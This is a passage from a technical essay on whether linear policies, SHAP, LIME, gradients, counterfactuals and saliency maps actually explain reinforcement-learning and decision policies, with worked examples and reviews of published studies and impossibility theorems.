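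This matters most when the law protects the feature. Haufe and colleagues point out that a weight on sex or race may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it cancels the attribute's influence on other features. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose. They are right about what a weight reveals about the world, but the weight still directly explains how the model computes the score. If a clerk has recorded the wrong age, correcting it will change the score by exactly half a unit for each year of error. A reviewer can rely on the weight to calculate that change, but still needs evidence about the population before calling the policy discriminatory.

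### Constructed features and long lists of weights

The two-unit neural thermostat turned the heating on if 1.5·a − 0.8·b exceeded 0.5. This is a weighted sum, so the policy is linear in a and b. But a and b are themselves outputs of nonlinear units, so the weights don't show how the outdoor temperature affected the decision. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) distinguish policies that are linear in the state from those that are linear in constructed features. The second kind may perform better, but they regard the transformations as an obstacle to interpretation. A reviewer who is told that a policy is linear therefore learns very little without also knowing what the features are.

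In a milder case, *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) adds the square and cube of years of education to a linear rule for assigning people to a programme, and finds the resulting rules less interpretable. The effect of one more year of schooling depends on how many years the person already has, so a reviewer cannot read it from a single weight. The reviewer could still plot the curve and understand it, because years of education are a familiar quantity. If the features were anonymous or computed by a network, the plot's axis might not represent anything meaningful.

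A linear policy's size can also make it hard to read. The car's policy needs nine numbers. A policy for a simulated running robot that Kohler and colleagues also use, with 17 features and six motor commands, needs 108. One for the Atari game Seaquest, with 180 features and 18 actions, needs 3,258. Every contribution is still exact, but a list of 180 contributions does little to explain a decision. Akrour and colleagues doubt that linear policies remain interpretable in such settings, especially when few of the weights are zero.

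People may struggle well before that point. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. Participants who saw two weights best anticipated the model's predictions, while those who saw all eight did worst in an unplanned analysis.

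More worryingly, people in the first experiment who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model when it greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and the difference almost disappeared when they added a note that the apartment was unusual. People who could see the weights also did better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. The participants were members of the public, and a bank's validator with a week to work might do much better. Still, these were linear models with at most eight features, and showing the weights did not by itself help people catch mistakes. It seems sensible for reviewers to form a view of a case before they look at the policy's arithmetic.

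### What an action leads to

The weights show that the policy pushes the car at −0.5 to the left because of its position and velocity. They don't show why pushing left makes sense when the flag is on the right. The immediate reward doesn't explain it either, because Gymnasium gives −1 per step whatever the car does. After one step, the velocity is −0.0212 with a push to the left and −0.0192 with a push to the right, which gives little apparent reason to choose either.

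In the equations of motion, the engine changes the car's velocity by 0.001 at each step, while the slope changes it by up to 0.0025. Between positions −0.39 and 0.39, the slope pulls the car back harder than the engine can push it forward, so the car has to climb the opposite hill first to build up speed. The benefit of pushing left arrives dozens of steps later. The scores don't measure that benefit, even indirectly. Kohler and colleagues fitted the weights to reproduce a neural network's choices of action, so a high score means only that the network would probably have chosen the same action.

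The equations also show that the odd rule near the flag is a defect only for slow cars. At position 0.45 and velocity 0.03, the car reaches the flag in two steps whether the engine pushes left or right. From the same position at velocity 0.01, the policy's push to the left stops the car at about 0.48 and it rolls back into the valley, although pushing steadily to the right would have got it to the flag in five steps. A rough energy calculation suggests that a car starting at rest at −0.5 reaches this stretch at a velocity of about 0.03, which is fast enough for the rule to be harmless.

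A reviewer can find the oddity from the weights alone, but judging it requires a model of how the car moves. Gymnasium provides an exact one. A hospital has no comparable model of its patients, so a reviewer who found the same kind of oddity in a dosing policy could not calculate its effects.

### Linear rules in medicine and public programmes

The difficulty is smaller when each person gets a single decision, as in most rules that assign people to a treatment or a programme. Linear rules have attracted particular interest for such decisions, largely because officials and doctors must be able to state the rules they use.

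Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, work with a trial of a US job-training programme that offered its services to a random two-thirds of 11,204 adults. They look for a rule of the form

offer training if β₀ + β₁ × education + β₂ × prior earnings > 0

and choose the weights that would have produced the highest average earnings. To estimate the result of a candidate rule, they keep only the people whose treatment in the trial happened to match it. They then count each person offered training 1.5 times and each person not offered it three times, which makes up for the people they left out. They exclude race, gender and age because policymakers usually can't base decisions on them, and they choose education and earnings partly because officials can verify both. A more flexible method gave a higher estimated gain, but it divided people into irregular patches, and they warn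 that such a rule may be difficult to use where the public expects clear criteria.

Their results also show that the reason read from a linear rule can depend on how the rule was derived. The rule they chose has a negative weight on prior earnings, so higher earnings count against an applicant. When they derived a linear rule from an ordinary regression on the same trial, the weight was positive. A rejection letter could state either rule in one sentence, but the two rules would give contradictory reasons about earnings. After programme costs, the estimated gain was $712 per person for the first rule and $466 for the second, but the 95% interval for the first ran from a loss of $107 to a gain of $1,532. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* reports a similar reversal between linear rules that rest on different assumptions about the programme's effects. One favours people with lower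 earnings and treats 95% of the population, and the other treats 69%.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, consider only linear policies because these are interpretable and the best one is practical to compute. They cite uses in medicine and pricing, and apply their method to deciding which customers to target with insurance products. They also say that job-training places are often allocated by linear rules, citing Kitagawa and Tetenov, but those two worked out their rule after the trial was over. They write that the weights measure each feature's importance for a treatment, but this is true only if the features share a common scale and don't overlap much.

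Some institutions have used linear models to make live decisions. Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason. The choice has a drawback, because borrowers who know what counts can improve their scores without becoming more able to repay, for instance by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same amount.

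Oralytics, a trial that sent people prompts about brushing their teeth, used a linear model to decide when to send one. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) sets out the model, in which one weighted sum estimates how much better sending a prompt would be than not sending one. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how the algorithm converted what the model had learned into a probability and sent a prompt at random with that probability, while a separate program picked the wording at random. A positive estimate therefore did not guarantee a prompt. To explain why a prompt arrived on Tuesday morning, a reviewer needs the weights, the model's state that morning, and the result of the random draw.

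*Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (2023) reports a field experiment on encouraging immigrants to apply for citizenship. The researchers wanted a rule that officials wary of black boxes would accept. They present a linear rule as one option but favour small decision trees, because people with no statistical training can follow a tree diagram.

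## How do feature attributions and counterfactuals explain a nonlinear policy?

A linear policy uses the same feature weights in every state, but in a nonlinear policy a feature's effect depends on the state. Post-hoc methods produce a substitute for those weights, one state at a time, and differ mainly in how they change a feature. They can move it by a tiny amount, move it by a moderate amount, treat it as unknown, or move it just far enough to flip the action.

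The two-unit neural thermostat is small enough for us to try most of this by hand. It heats when its score, 1.5·a − 0.8·b, is above 0.5, where a = max(0, 21 − T − 0.1·O) and b = max(0, N − 0.5·T + 8). Suppose the room temperature T is 20.5 °C, the outdoor temperature O is 10 °C and the number of people N is 1. Both units output zero, so the score is zero and the heating stays off.

### Gradients

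A gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature moves slightly while the others stay fixed. Software computes these rates from the network's weights, so they are exact, and the analyst only has to choose which output to examine.

If the room were at 16 °C, both units would be active, and the slopes would be −1.1 per degree in the room, −0.15 per degree outside and −0.8 per person. At 20.5 °C all three slopes are zero, because no tiny change activates either unit. But the heating would come on if the room were one degree cooler, so the zeros don't mean that temperature has nothing to do with the heating being off. The gradient is accurate for tiny changes, which reviewers seldom ask about.

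### LIME

LIME fits a linear model to the policy's behaviour near one state. It makes many altered copies of the state, runs the policy on each, and finds the weighted sum of features that best matches the policy's outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The feature weights in that sum are the explanation.

The analyst has to decide how wide a range counts as "near". If only the room temperature varies around 20.5 °C and, for simplicity, every temperature in the range is weighted equally, a range of 0.4 degrees either way gives a fitted slope of zero, one degree gives −0.23, and two degrees gives −0.47. The policy itself has a slope of zero above 20 °C and −1.5 between 18 and 20 °C, so the last two results are weighted averages of these two slopes and don't match the policy's slope at any temperature. LIME's output shows only that a linear model with these weights approximates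 the policy tolerably well, on average, over the neighbourhood the analyst chose.

Images require more choices. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes how LIME divides a picture into patches, blacks out different combinations of them, and fits the linear model to the results. The resulting explanation depends heavily on how the software draws the patches. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings for LIME and similar methods. They note that people often adjust these settings by hand until the saliency maps look reasonable, which doesn't guarantee that the maps match what the network does.

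### SHAP and the two alarms

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the policy's output. Let v(C) be the average output when we know only the features in the set C. For a policy with n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is the change in the average output when we learn feature i on top of C. The fraction in front makes the result an average over every order in which we could learn the features one by one.

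To compute v(C), the method needs values for the features it treats as unknown. It usually takes them from a reference set (also called background data) that the analyst chooses, typically a sample of training cases.

For example, a policy might shut down a machine only if two alarms are both on. Its output is f = x₁·x₂, where 1 means on, and both alarms are on now. With two features, each of the two terms in the sum has a weight of ½.

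| | Reference set A: all four combinations equally likely | Reference set B: alarm 1 always on, alarm 2 on half the time |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither known) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| v(alarm 1 known) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(alarm 2 known) | 1/2 | 1 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of alarm 1 | ½·(1/2 − 1/4) + ½·(1 − 1/2) = 3/8 | ½·(1/2 − 1/2) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Share of alarm 2 | ½·(1/2 − 1/4) + ½·(1 − 1/2) = 3/8 | ½·(1 − 1/2) + ½·(1 − 1/2) = 1/2 |

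The policy and the state are the same in both columns. With set B, a reviewer could easily conclude that alarm 1 had no part in the shutdown, although the machine would have kept running if alarm 1 had been off. The zero is correct, but it measures only how much alarm 1 distinguishes this case from the cases in the reference set, and alarm 1 is on in all of them.

The shares always add up to the output minus its average over the reference set, which here is 3/4 for set A and 1/2 for set B. Once v is fixed, SHAP is also the only division that satisfies four axioms of fair attribution, as its advocates stress. But the axioms don't specify which v to use, and the table shows how much the shares depend on it.

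### Choosing the reference set

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows the same effect on a model that simply adds up its features. If the reference set is a single point with every feature at zero, each feature's share equals its value. If the set is 100 random points between 0 and 10, each share is roughly the value minus five, so a feature with a value of 3 gets a share of about −2 instead of 3. Zero is an obvious stand-in for "absent" here because we know how the model works, but there is no obvious stand-in for a network that nobody understands.

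Even two random background samples from the same data can produce different explanations. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) computed SHAP values for deep learning models trained on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Both the values and the ranking of the variables changed from sample to sample, though larger samples reduced this variation. The rankings were more reliable at the top and bottom than in the middle, which helps a reviewer who wants only the main factor.

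Random variation is easier to fix than the choice of which population to sample, which is a matter of judgement. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that this choice should follow from the contrast the user wants explained. A refused borrower could reasonably ask why the bank treated her differently from applicants in general, or from applicants it approved. If she has a steady job and so does nearly everyone the bank approves, her job will receive only a small attribution when she is compared with approved applicants, however much it matters to the policy. A SHAP value is therefore incomplete unless its reference set is reported with it.

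### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the state that makes the policy act differently. The analyst chooses how to measure "smallest", which features may change and, if there are more than two actions, which other action to aim for.

For the thermostat at 20.5 °C, the heating comes on if the room is more than 0.83 degrees cooler, or if it is more than 8.33 degrees colder outside. No change in the number of people has that effect. The room change is much smaller in degrees. But if the room usually varies over 2 degrees and the outdoor temperature over 30, the room has to change by 42% of its range and the outdoor temperature by only 28%, so the outdoor change is smaller relative to its range. Both counterfactuals are true, and which one the tenant is told depends on how the changes are measured.

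Anyone with access to the policy can check a counterfactual by running the policy once on the changed state. The check requires no reference set or fitted model, which seems to me an advantage over the attribution methods for a reviewer who distrusts the explainer. However, a counterfactual gives only one point on the other side of the boundary. It doesn't show what the policy does at other points, including those slightly further away in the same direction.

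Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on explaining reinforcement learning. One difficulty is that the counterfactual state has to be one the system could reach. For example, if it were 8.4 degrees colder outside, the room would probably not still be at 20.5 °C.

### States that never occur

The same difficulty affects LIME and SHAP, and it is more serious for policies than for many other models because physical laws and the policy's own earlier actions make the features depend on one another. If SHAP treats solar radiation as unknown and replaces it with a value from a random case, it may combine the outdoor temperature of a January night with the sunshine of a July noon. The policy will still produce an output for that state, but training did not shape that output. The attribution then depends partly on how the policy behaves in states it will never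 encounter.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) avoids impossible states by averaging only over states that the policy visits. It computes v(C) as the policy's average output over the visited states that match the present state on the known features. Restricting the average in this way has a side effect that a reviewer needs to know about.

Suppose the two alarms always go on and off together, and are on half the time. A second policy, g = x₁, does not use alarm 2, but it makes the same decision as the shutdown policy f = x₁·x₂ in every state that occurs.

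| Policy and method | Share of alarm 1 | Share of alarm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, filling in unknown features at random | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| g, filling in unknown features at random | 1/2 | 0 |
| f or g, averaging over visited states | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Filling in features at random distinguishes f from g, but only by running them on states that never occur, where one alarm is on and the other is off. Averaging over visited states gives alarm 2 half of the credit under g, even though g doesn't use it, because alarm 1 is on whenever alarm 2 is. The same averaging could give sex a non-zero attribution in a lender's policy that never reads it, simply because sex correlates with income. Someone investigating discrimination might want to know about that correlation, but the attribution doesn't prove that the policy uses sex.

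Attributions are also hard to review when a policy takes images as input. Qian and colleagues use a network to compress each Atari screen into 16 numbers and then attribute the action to those numbers. Even if the calculation is sound, a reviewer cannot dispute an attribution to "feature 7". One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents chose the same action throughout the recorded episodes. If the output never changes, v(C) is the same for every set and all the shares are zero. The measured values were indeed negligible, but a bar chart that stretches negligible values to fill the page looks like any other, so the caption has to warn readers to check the scale.

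### Action, expected return or predicted value

A feature attribution divides a number among the input features, and a policy has more than one number that can be divided this way. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three. The behaviour is the probability that the policy takes a certain action. The outcome is the expected return, where the return is the total future reward. The prediction is an estimate of the expected return, usually made by a network trained alongside the policy.

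The alarms show how much these attributions can differ. When all four combinations are equally likely, each alarm gets 3/8 of the decision to shut the machine down. Suppose that shutting down and carrying on would give the same return in this state. To attribute the outcome, Beechey and Şimşek compute the return if the policy chose its action in this one state without knowing certain features, then followed its usual behaviour. Hiding the alarms might change the action but not the return, so both alarms get zero. Learning that both alarms are on probably lowers the predicted return, so they get negative shares of the prediction. An engineer who asked why the machine stopped would be badly misled by a chart of the outcome or prediction attributions, and couldn't tell from its appearance that it was the wrong chart.

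Huber and colleagues tested feature attribution methods on Atari agents that choose moves by estimating the return from each. These estimates reflect both how good the situation is and how good the move is. Most of the methods regularly highlighted the on-screen score, which indicates how well the game is going but seems a poor reason to choose one move over another. SARFA, a method that isolates what is specific to the chosen move, did not highlight the score in any map they examined.

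Attributing the total reward to features in one state leaves out the sequence of actions. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that includes it. The method adds a small random shift to every action just before the system carries it out, records many episodes, and fits a simplified model with one cause and one effect, the total reward. The cause is a summary of the states and actions that best accounts for the differences in reward. Because the system carries out the shifted actions, the environment produces the states that follow, and none of them are invented. The method found behavioural patterns and biases in a pendulum controller and a table tennis robot. It requires disturbing the actions many times, which is easy in a simulator but unacceptable on a hospital ward.

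### Approximation errors

The SHAP formula uses v(C) for every subset C of the features. Two alarms have four subsets, but a policy with 36 features has about 69 billion, and each requires an average over states, so in practice people estimate SHAP values instead of computing them exactly.

Beechey and Şimşek train one network to estimate v(C) and another to estimate the shares. They tested this on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, small enough to compute the exact answer. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, so the threshold is not very strict when eight features divide a total of at most 1. The second network was less accurate when it learned from the first network's estimates instead of exact values, so errors in the first network affected the second. Beechey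 and Şimşek also propose a variant that skips the first network and learns from single sampled states. In the small game, it took half the training and matched the accuracy obtained with exact values.

Beechey and Şimşek's largest version of the game has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training stabilized reliably, but they make clear that this doesn't measure accuracy, because a low training error shows only that the second network reproduces the first network's approximations. They print one explanation from this game, which credits the most recent guesses and gives no credit to the unused rows. They say it appears to fit a logical strategy but warn against reading too much into it. They are right to be cautious, because a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a correct one, and at this size there is nothing better to compare it with.

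They also found that errors were larger when they trained the explaining networks on data from earlier versions of the policy instead of the current one, even after a statistical correction. In another experiment, they trained the explaining networks alongside a policy that was still learning. The errors jumped whenever the policy improved quickly, unless the explaining networks got at least ten updates for each update of the policy. A reviewer of a policy in use should therefore check that an explanation belongs to the version that made the decision.

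### What tests of saliency maps found

The best-known test of whether such explanations are accurate concerns Atari agents. Researchers make saliency maps for these agents by computing gradients, or by blurring or masking part of the screen and measuring how much the output changes. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that were based on saliency maps. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

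Atrey and colleagues then tested such claims by changing the state of the game rather than the pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a well-known interpretation is that agents learn to aim at gaps in the wall. The saliency maps do highlight the area around a gap. But when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting on the gap grew weaker or stronger depending on the direction, and moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore it. The agent had therefore not learned a general rule about gaps.

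In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance varied with the change, often because it died early, but the highlighting on the score stayed almost the same. The maps therefore did not show which changes would harm performance. A third hypothesis, that the maps highlight enemies more strongly as they get closer, had looked true to people watching the game but was false even in the unaltered game.

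These experiments are seven years old and used agents from a single training method. They mainly challenge how people interpreted the saliency maps. The map of the gap may have accurately shown which pixels affected the output in that frame, but the mistake was to infer a strategy from it. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

Huber and colleagues later tested the maps themselves. They replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the maps changed. For one popular method, scrambling the output layer made little difference, although that layer affects the action most directly. The method had been measuring changes in all the outputs, and the problem largely disappeared when they measured only the chosen action. They also hid the whole screen, uncovered it starting with the areas each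 map ranked most important, and recorded how quickly the agent's original preference came back. No method did well in every version of this test. In two of the four games, random maps beat every method when the test hid pixels with noise and measured the value specific to the chosen move. Switching one method to grey masking and another to blurring gave the best results on that test in both games, but these two versions did only about as well as random maps when the test hid pixels in black. The maps show the agent's sensitivity to one kind of disturbance, which may not carry over to another.

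*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) reported more encouraging results. The study added up the saliency on each object over 50 frames, rather than interpreting single frames, and compared agents from four training methods, with ten agents per method. In Breakout, agents from two of the methods had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two. Recolouring the bricks made the first group fail almost completely at some stages of training but did not harm the second. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which had attracted little saliency, affected neither group. In a version of Pong with two balls, when agents could not reach both, they mostly went for the one with more saliency.

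Here the maps predicted something that the agents' scores did not show, and three other saliency methods gave the same result for the bricks. That is better evidence for saliency maps than existed in 2019. It came from averages over many frames, objects that people had labelled in advance, and an experiment to check each prediction. Beylier and colleagues say that the saliency figures alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature.

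### A trading policy and its SHAP plots

Studies of financial policies often explain a policy's decisions without checking the explanation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, Liu and Yang (2025) trained a policy called CAFPO that decides each month how much of each of 200 large US stocks to buy or sell short. Its inputs are factors, which are summary returns that many stocks have in common, constructed by a neural network from the stocks' returns and 94 company characteristics. In a backtest from 2000 to 2020, the policy earned a compound return of 24.6%. Liu and Yang used SHAP to show which factors drove its decisions, and concluded that this provides transparency and builds users' trust.

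Their main example is the software company Oracle in 2020. In April the policy held a large positive position, the market factor had the largest SHAP value, and the market rose strongly. They write that the policy "acts perfectly by putting weight on the Market factor". In December the policy bet against Oracle and lost money when the price rose. The size and market factors contributed most to that position.

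The plot comes from a baseline, so it does not explain CAFPO. The baseline uses five published factors, such as the return on the whole market and the difference in returns between small and large companies, and earned 2.9% over the same period. Those factors have familiar names, which makes the plot easy to read. The economic meaning of CAFPO's own factors is much less clear.

Liu and Yang also misread the SHAP values. SHAP divides the size of the Oracle position among the policy's inputs. A large value for the market factor means that recent market returns pushed the position up relative to a reference set, which they don't name. It doesn't mean that the policy was betting on the market. A profitable month doesn't show that the attribution was right either, since a policy can make money for reasons that aren't in the chart. For the whole portfolio, Liu and Yang average the absolute values,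 so the chart can't show whether a factor made the policy buy or sell.

The Oracle plot supports the hypothesis that recent market returns influenced the baseline's April position more than the other four factors did. Anyone with the policy could test this by replacing those returns with ordinary ones, rerunning April and checking whether the position shrinks. Liu and Yang do not report this test.

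*Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (Raj, 2025) reports that SHAP identified the Treasury bill spread and recent volatility as the dominant drivers of a portfolio policy, and that this improves trust in the strategy. It includes no SHAP values or plots. The paper defines the policy's state as containing only asset returns and the estimated probabilities of different market conditions. Spreads and volatility help produce those probabilities, so they could influence the policy indirectly. But SHAP applied to the policy can attribute its output only to the policy's own inputs, and Raj doesn't explain how two quantities that aren't inputs ranked highest.

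## When does a post-hoc explanation reveal anything beyond the action itself?

An attribution can be calculated correctly and still leave a reviewer knowing no more about the policy than the action already showed. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) defines this problem and works out when it arises for gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors.

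A post-hoc explanation reveals something beyond the action when it allows its recipient to rule out possibilities that the action alone leaves open. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns €3,000 a month. The reviewer knows that the policy approves everyone whose income reaches a certain limit, but doesn't know the limit. The refusal shows that it is above €3,000. The bank then adds that the policy would have approved the applicant at €3,400. From this counterfactual, the reviewer can conclude that the limit is at most €3,400 and that the policy would also approve anyone who earns €3,500, neither of which the refusal alone established.

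Now suppose the reviewer knows nothing about how the policy uses income. The counterfactual is still true, but it shows only what happens at €3,400. The policy could refuse at €3,500, approve at €3,600 and refuse again at €3,700.

### Ruling out policies

Let F be the class of policies that the reviewer considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most ten levels. The deployed policy f is one of them, and x₀ is the state in question. The action narrows the class, and the explanation may narrow it further:

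```
F_predict = the policies in F that give the same output as f at x₀
F_explain = the policies in F_predict for which the same explanation
            at x₀ would also be correct
```

Günther and colleagues call an explanation non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, even by one policy. An explanation can meet this definition and still reveal little. The output of a decision tree stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient at an income of €3,000 rules out trees with a threshold at exactly €3,000, but not the same trees with the threshold moved to €2,999.99.

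Their main definition therefore concerns the list of outputs that a policy gives for n other states drawn at random. An explanation is informative if, with probability above zero over the draw, it rules out at least one list that was possible before, meaning one that F_predict allows but F_explain does not. If that probability is zero, the explanation is uninformative.

This test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to rule out one list for one unlikely draw. Passing therefore proves little, though failing is serious. An accurate explanation can still fail. For example, "The policy refused you because it refuses applications like yours" is accurate but rules out nothing.

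### A line with ripples

For a linear policy, the output and the gradient at one state determine the whole policy, so the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. Günther and colleagues prove that this no longer holds at all if the policy may deviate even slightly from a straight line.

A single feature is enough to see why. Let x be an applicant's yearly income in units of €100,000, and let the policy's score be

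f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The score never differs from x by more than 0.01, so on an ordinary plot it looks like a straight line. Its slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which runs from −9 to 11 and back every €628. Here are two applicants whose incomes differ by €314:

| Income | Score | Slope | Change that the slope predicts for a rise to €30,000 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20,106 | 0.201 | 11 | +1.09 | +0.09 |
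| €20,420 | 0.204 | −9 | −0.86 | +0.09 |

Both slopes are correct, but the first applicant would conclude that a raise helps enormously and the second that it hurts. A raise would actually help both by the same modest amount.

The general proof works the same way. Given any rippled line that fits the action and any finite list of other states, we can choose a patch around x₀ small enough to contain none of those states. A tiny wiggle inside the patch is enough to make the line's slope at x₀ match the explanation. The outputs at the listed states don't change, so the explanation rules out nothing about them.

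A limit on how fast the slope changes helps, because a different slope at x₀ then requires different outputs in a whole neighbourhood, and a random draw has some chance of landing there. A limit on the slope itself doesn't help, because the slope can stay within that limit and still change abruptly.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The other methods follow a similar pattern.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reviewer knows only that the policy is | Informative if the reviewer knows |
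|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with a limit on the slope | a limit on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | that the policy is a tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a limit on the tree's depth, or on how fast the score changes if the bank also reports the counterfactual's score |
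| The closest counterfactual | | that the policy is a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The SHAP result is the least obvious because SHAP averages over many states. However, the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the policy's average output and its outputs in states that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If features such as income vary continuously, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such states. A tree of unlimited depth can then give each sampled state any output, using a separate tiny end point for each, and restore the average by adjusting its output in an unused region. A tree with at most K levels of tests has at most 2^K end points, so a large enough sample can use them all, leaving none to correct the average.

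The proof depends on features that vary continuously. With on/off features, a reviewer who knows the reference set can sometimes work out the entire policy from one SHAP explanation. When all four combinations of the two alarms were equally likely, each alarm had a share of 3/8 in the shutdown. The shares add up to 3/4 and the output was 1, so the average output must be 1/4. If the policy can only output 0 or 1, it must output 0 for the other three combinations.

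An anchor is a rule that describes a box around the case, together with its precision, the share of cases in the box that get the same decision. For example, an anchor might state that 95% of applicants with income above €3,000 and no missed payments are approved. If the precision is 100%, the reviewer knows the decision everywhere in the box. But at 95%, a deep enough tree can still produce any combination of decisions for a finite sample from the box and reach the 95% through its decisions on the other cases there.

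How much a counterfactual reveals depends on whether anyone has proved that no closer one exists. If the applicant's nearest approval is €400 away, every smaller change still leads to refusal, so the reviewer learns the decision across a whole region. But Günther and colleagues point out that the software people use in practice searches by rules of thumb and gives no such guarantee, so its counterfactuals reveal only the decision at one point.

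Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that anchors with exceptions don't overlap. The results also hold when the explainer is honest and computes everything exactly, so they don't depend on the conflicts of interest that worried Bordt and colleagues.

### What the theorems imply for one trained network

The theorems describe a class of policies, but a bank deploys a single network, which training may have made far smoother than the class allows. Günther and colleagues show that a recipient who knows only that a policy belongs to the rich class can't tell whether its gradient is misleading. They don't show that a particular network's gradient misleads anyone, because they deliberately avoid defining how complex a single policy is.

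How much an explanation reveals therefore depends as much on what the recipient already knows as on the policy. An engineer who has the network's weights already knows which policy it is, so an explanation can't narrow it down further, though it may save the engineer a lot of work. The theorems apply to an applicant who has only a decision and a chart.

The definition also counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, a strict standard that statisticians may find odd. Suppose the 95% anchor is correct, and a reviewer picks 20 applicants at random from the box. The chance that the policy refuses all of them is about 1 in 10²⁶. Under the definition, this outcome is still possible because some deep tree refuses exactly those 20 people and approves nearly everyone else. But the bank fixed its policy before the reviewer chose the sample, so the reviewer can reasonably expect about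 19 approvals.

A SHAP explanation contains the same kind of statistical information. If the output for an approved applicant is 1 and her shares add up to 0.3, the policy approves 70% of the reference set. This is real information about other people, but it doesn't show what the policy would have done if her own file had been different. Günther and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave arguments from high probability to future work. The objection greatly weakens their results on anchors and somewhat weakens those on SHAP. It doesn't affect their results on gradients, because a slope at one point doesn't imply any such percentage.

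### Guessing a policy's behaviour from SHAP values

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) addresses the question applicants are most likely to ask, which is whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. It considers every attribution method with two properties. First, the shares add up to the output minus its average over the reference set. Second, if the policy is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each share depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference point to the actual state.

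A SHAP value for income does not show whether more income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Suppose one policy scores applicants by their income x and another by 1 − x, and incomes in the reference set are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An applicant with an income of 0.5 gets a score of 0.5 from both policies. That is also the average score under both, so income has a SHAP value of zero in each case, even though more income would raise the score under the first policy and lower it under the second. A positive SHAP value would not show the direction either, because a score can be well above average at a point where it falls as income rises.

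The theorem extends this to any SHAP value and any behaviour near the applicant. For each combination of the two, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a policy that has both, by keeping the policy fixed near the applicant and changing it elsewhere until the average gives the chosen SHAP value. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent such policies, so no way of interpreting SHAP values can beat guessing across the whole class. If a rule recognises every rising policy with a probability of at least 80%, there is some falling policy that it recognises with a probability of at most 20%. Ignoring the SHAP value and answering "rising" 80% of the time would do equally well.

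This is another result about the worst case in a class, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, some of tabular data and others of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked if the attributions could predict whether raising the feature was better than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

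SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the simpler tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result matters less for review because each feature was a single pixel, and hardly anyone needs to know what one pixel does. The table results are more worrying because they are the best evidence that ordinary training does not make a network simple enough for a reviewer to answer this question from its SHAP values.

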